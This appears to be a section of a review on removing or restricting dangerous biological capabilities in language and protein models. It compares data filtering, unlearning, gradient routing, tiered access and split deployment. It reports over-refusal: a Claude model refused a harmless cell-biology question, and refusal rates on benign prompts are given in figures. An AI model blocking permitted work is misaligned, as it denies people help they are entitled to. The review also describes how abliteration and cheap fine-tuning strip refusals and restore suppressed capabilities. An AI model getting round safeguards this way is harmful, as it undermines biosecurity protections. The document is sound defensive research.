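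Combining defences helps only if they block different attacks. A defence against one attack may do nothing against another, as Proud and Fram showed with refusals in Qwen3-8B. They trained three copies of the model in the ordinary way to refuse questions about invented film directors, and three others to refuse them even while the refusal direction was deleted from their activations. After abliteration, which removes that direction from the weights, the first three copies refused nothing, while the other three still refused 89% to nearly 100% of the questions. But eight steps of fine-tuning, the smallest amount tested, cut refusals to 20% or less in all six, so testing only abliteration would have overstated how well the second group was protected.

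### An open-weight developer before pretraining

Document filtering has the best evidence for a developer who plans to publish a model's weights and has not yet started pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues ran their filter in about a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs. At $4 per GPU-hour, the price assumed in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, this would cost

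80 × 36 × $4 ≈ $11,500

That is small compared with the cost of pretraining, but over 200 times the price of one of the fine-tuning attacks, which took about $50 of computing. The filter's value therefore depends on how hard it is for an attacker to find good training data. Adding circuit breaking after pretraining takes little compute and protects the released model against some prompts.

Gradient routing is a better fit if the developer cannot label the corpus well or wants to keep a full version of the model for its own use. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the modules for sensitive subjects before publishing the weights, so that users could not switch them back on. The evidence for gradient routing is more limited, because the attacks on routed models used far less text than the one O'Brien and colleagues ran.

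Filtering offers much less protection when the missing data is free and easy to use, as it was for the protein models. In that case, a developer may have to keep the weights private. Filtering is also a poor choice against general tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. In computer security, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can hinder attackers without also hindering defenders.

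A filter can also fail, so the developer should attack the finished model before publishing it. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing it in stages, for example to beta testers or a limited group first. The developer could also offer fine-tuning on its own servers for a while and watch what customers try to teach the model. If customers bring back the dangerous capability, the developer can still withdraw the model.

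### A developer who finds the danger after training

If a dangerous capability turns up in a finished model that runs only on in-house servers, the developer can restrict access immediately and edit the model as a further barrier. RMU is a reasonable choice for the edit because it performed best overall in Fan and colleagues' comparison. If customers can fine-tune the model, K-FADE may suit better because the developer can reapply its saved weight change after each fine-tuning job.

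A developer who had planned to publish the weights is in a harder position. Proud and Fram looked for an edit for this situation that would survive fine-tuning and abliteration and leave neighbouring skills intact. None of the methods they tried did all of this, and they conclude that unlearning after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". They tested only harmless stand-ins, but the recovery tests on WMDP support their conclusion.

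The safest way to prepare a model for open release is to filter the corpus and retrain from scratch. Restarting from a checkpoint partway through pretraining would save money but lose much of the benefit, as Rathi and Radford found when they started filtering late. UNDO might take less compute than retraining, but it has been fully effective only in very small models.

The developer could also publish only part of the model. In the split deployments that Casper and colleagues describe, users run some of the layers on their own machines and the developer runs the rest on a server. This slows the model because the two sides have to exchange data for every token. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, and researchers do not know how much harder this becomes as the hidden part grows. Splitting may therefore be more useful as a trial before a full release than as a permanent safeguard.

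Withholding the weights achieves less if equally capable models are already public, a point GovAI made about Evo 2. Proud and Fram believe that open-weight models in general are not yet dangerous enough to make removing dangerous capabilities from the weights critical, which would leave some time to develop better methods. They plan to try deeper edits followed by repair, using a model trained on filtered data as the teacher. They also want to test whether a developer can disrupt the links between the steps of a dangerous task while leaving the individual facts in place for harmless work.

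### A company serving the public and vetted biologists

A company that hosts its model can give different customers different access, but it first has to decide which topics to restrict and for whom. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a benchmark that does this by dividing 542 prompts into three tiers. The most restricted tier covers a narrow set of the highest-risk topics. The middle tier covers potentially risky research that SecureBio thinks verified researchers should be able to ask about. The last tier covers ordinary biology, including borderline topics, and should be open to everyone.

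The simplest way to enforce such tiers is to serve one model to everyone and relax its refusals and classifiers for vetted users. The company can then correct mistakes without pretraining again. For example, OpenAI provided several versions of the same model for SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), each with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio found the model highly capable in biology, so the safeguards restrict access to knowledge the model has.

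An early version of the model with the classifiers switched off rarely refused requests about evading screening. Versions with the full safeguards always refused them, so the classifiers made up for the model's failure to refuse. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of these requests even without the classifiers.

Classifiers and refusals can also block legitimate work, and how much they block can change without notice. In SecureBio's repeated tests, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026.

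In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher asked several models how a soap-like plant compound breaks open human cells in clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while four leading open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist scored the two best answers, both from open-weight models, at 85%, and an answer from the earlier Claude Opus 5 at 75%. One question and one grader cannot establish which models are better at biology, but the case suggests that excessive refusals may drive biologists to models with no access controls.

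If the company wants more protection against jailbreaks, it can serve the public a model that never learned the sensitive subject. For one subject and two groups of users, it can do this without GRAM by pretraining a model on filtered text and then training a copy further on virology for the biologists. When Roland and colleagues tried this for each of their four subjects, the results were similar to those of filtering, and the training took no more compute than one ordinary model. But every version needs its own full set of weights. A LoRA branch takes less storage and works well when only one is active.

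GRAM becomes more attractive when customers need many combinations of topics, or when labels are incomplete. Roland and colleagues tested it on children's stories, increasing the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of text on them the same. The model remained close to an ordinary one on retained topics, and its compute ratio on general stories stayed around 0.88. Removal became slightly less effective as the number of topics grew.

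O'Brien and colleagues suggest a third arrangement that uses filtered models' ability to read supplied text. The company would serve everyone a filtered model but let only vetted users search a database of dual-use research. It could then add papers or withdraw a user's access without training. To stop other users from supplying such papers themselves, it could apply circuit breaking as a detachable LoRA adapter and switch it off for vetted users. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering and circuit breaking together, but not with a database and two groups of users.

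The database would probably work well for looking up facts. For harder research, the biologists may need a model trained on virology, especially if models without that training are worse at finding and using papers. The company should test both options on the biologists' own tasks before choosing. Unless the company also sells fine-tuning, resistance to recovery fine-tuning matters less in all of these arrangements, because users never receive the weights.

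### What developers report doing

Leading language models depend heavily on safeguards outside the weights. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that 95% of frontier language models have documented safeguards, mostly filters that run while the model is in use. Only 1.4% of biological AI models that are not language models have documented safeguards, and those few rarely use such filters, relying more often on filtered training data or further training.

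Several language model developers also report filtering their pretraining data. Shilov and colleagues cite documents from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google, including those for gpt-oss and Gemma. O'Brien and colleagues cite similar statements, including one in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but found in 2025 that none of the developers gave precise details of what they removed, how they found it, how much there was, or how they checked that the filter worked.

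Model cards often leave out how much data the developer filtered and how much compute the filtering took, which makes it hard to learn from failures. For example, Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues found one kind of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. The details of the filter may explain why it did worse than the one O'Brien and colleagues built, but outsiders cannot compare the two precisely. OpenAI was more open about attacks on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model with published results from hostile fine-tuning done before its release.

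Developers of biological models have described their exclusions more specifically. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open's developers removed a large set of viral proteins from their protein model's data. They reported that the model became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, while its performance on other proteins changed little. GovAI writes that in practice such exclusions slow or deter attackers but don't block them.

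According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary of the protein study, developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights. How well filtering justifies publication depends on how strong a recovery attack the model has survived, and the largest filtered protein model in the study regained the suppressed capability with about $80 of computing.
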